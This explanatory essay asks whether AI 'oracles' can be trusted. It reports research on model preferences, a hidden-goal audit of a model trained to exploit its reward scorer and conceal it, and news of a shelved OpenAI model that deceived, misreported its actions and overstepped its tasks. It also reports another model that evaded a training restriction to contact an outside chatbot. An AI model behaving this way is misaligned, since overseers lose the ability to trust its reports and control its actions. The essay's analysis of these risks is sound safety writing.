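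Users would have trouble noticing the problem, because the oracle's forecasts would keep coming true. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that an accurate record is a reason to trust a forecaster even when nobody knows how it succeeds, and that this trust helps hide a self-fulfilling forecast's effect on the result. One of its examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. Police send more patrols to those places and so record more crime there, which makes the prediction look correct even if no more crime took place there than elsewhere. People who can't follow an oracle's reasoning have to rely largely on its past accuracy, as followers of a tradition rely on its survival, even though the more harmful oracle could have the better record.

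### Whether present models have stable preferences

The bank example assumes a system that consistently pursues a high score, but researchers disagree about whether today's language models consistently pursue goals of their own.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models have coherent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and checked whether a single ranking could account for each model's choices. Larger models' choices fitted a single ranking more closely. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

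Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made choices that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that it might deny this preference if asked directly. They suspect that large models have similar rankings because they share training data. If so, probably no one designed these values, even though people designed the models.

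Most of this evidence comes from asking models what they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their own top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, though these answers were still about hypothetical situations. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their values had changed, but the researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

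Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a ranking to a fixed list of choices. They made some outcomes gradually better or worse and checked whether the models' choices followed. For instance, a model that prefers slightly cleaner air to a new museum should not prefer the museum to much cleaner air. For each of 100 outcomes, they wrote seven versions, ordered from least to most attractive, and compared them with 30 other statements. GPT-5.4 followed the right order in 41 per cent of these comparisons, or 59 per cent when it could reason before answering. A smaller version did better, at 54 per cent without reasoning and 74 per cent with it, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with size.

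The test is strict because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. But other work also casts doubt on the idea that a model has a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds patterns in the inconsistencies that random noise can't explain, and they remain when the wording and order of the question stay the same. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the setting in which a company uses a model changes the preferences it shows. A model might therefore have several sets of preferences with no stable set underlying them.

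For anyone deciding whether to trust an oracle, it matters more whether a model's preferences affect its other work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models. They first repeated the earlier method and found coherent rankings that predicted about 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and technical failure reports for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would supposedly pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

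A panel of other AI models, which did not know about the promised outcomes, judged the entries in pairs. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models that wrote the entries were able to do better, since entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 77 per cent of comparisons. They wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, winning about 40 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this effect may come from values the developers intended.

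The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, though that would not explain why harmful causes made a difference. Together, the studies suggest that many models have recognizable leanings when asked what they prefer, but not that those leanings drive their other work. This is somewhat reassuring, but an oracle that chose its forecasts to score well could cause a bank run even if it had no goal beyond forecasting.

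### A planted goal and a shelved model

Even if most models have no hidden goal, users would want to know that one could be found. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether teams could find a hidden goal in a model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers and not to reveal that it was doing so. Other teams, which did not know the goal, then tried to find it by questioning the model, examining its internal workings or searching its training data.

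Several teams succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Ordinary users also lack access, since companies seldom release their data. They therefore depend on the developer to look for unintended goals, although the developer has an interest in selling the model. The auditors also had a reason to expect that there was something to find, and a developer may not have one.

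Developers do sometimes hold a model back. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. News reports described the release as shelved, paused or cancelled, the last in the headline of Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

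These results don't establish that the model had a secret aim. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports, as an improvement, that the model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. A system that learns to finish tasks almost no matter what may overstep its instructions without having any other goal. But the difference may not matter much to a user who relies on the system's account of what it did.

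The public knows about the tests mainly from what OpenAI has told journalists. Still, the company gave up a product launch, so it had little reason to invent the problem. Mint also describes an incident eight days earlier when another OpenAI model got around a restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

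### Whether an unintended goal is worse than a selfish ruler

Most rulers need living subjects who can work. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a bandit who settles down and taxes one place treats its people better than bandits who rob and move on, because he wants something left to take next year. Suppose a district produces 100 sacks of grain without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces the harvest by one sack. A ruler who cares only about revenue will set the tax at 50 per cent. The harvest falls to 50 sacks, and he takes 25 and leaves 25. If he raised the tax to 80 per cent, he would collect only 16.

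This is a low standard of protection, and it fails when rulers can easily replace their workers or no longer need them. It did not protect the captives whom chiefs sacrificed. But rulers also share many of their subjects' dangers. A chief who eats manioc has the same reason as everyone else to want it safe, even if he doesn't know it can contain cyanide. Singh and colleagues expect rules to be less one-sided where enforcers and followers share more interests, and people who need the same food and water share at least some.

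An AI system doesn't depend on manioc for food or on savings in a bank, so its goals could conflict with people's in ways that no ruler's would. Once it had achieved its goal, the goal itself might give it no reason to spare anyone. But it also has no need for tribute, land or heirs. Many unintended goals would probably do little harm, such as a preference for tidy lists or for forecasts about questions that nobody can influence.

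Followers also know roughly what elites want, so they know which rules to suspect. If an AI oracle has a goal that nobody intended, nobody knows in advance which answers that goal affects. The oracle could be reliable about taxes and politics, where people expect a slant, but misleading about something they had no reason to check.

Whether a selfish elite or an AI oracle is worse depends on how likely the oracle is to have a bad goal and how much damage it could do. Suppose the elite is certain to take a fifth of its subjects' income, while the oracle has a 99 per cent chance of taking nothing and a 1 per cent chance of taking everything. The average loss from the oracle is only 1 per cent, but a community that loses everything cannot try again. An oracle that many people consult and that can also act for them has more ways to cause such a loss than one that only answers questions.

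The developer's interests offer some protection. A company that sells forecasts to banks would lose customers if one of them traced a bank run to its oracle, so it has a reason to look for goals that could cause one and train them away. It has much less reason to remove an unintended goal that makes money, such as keeping people in conversation or telling them what they want to hear.
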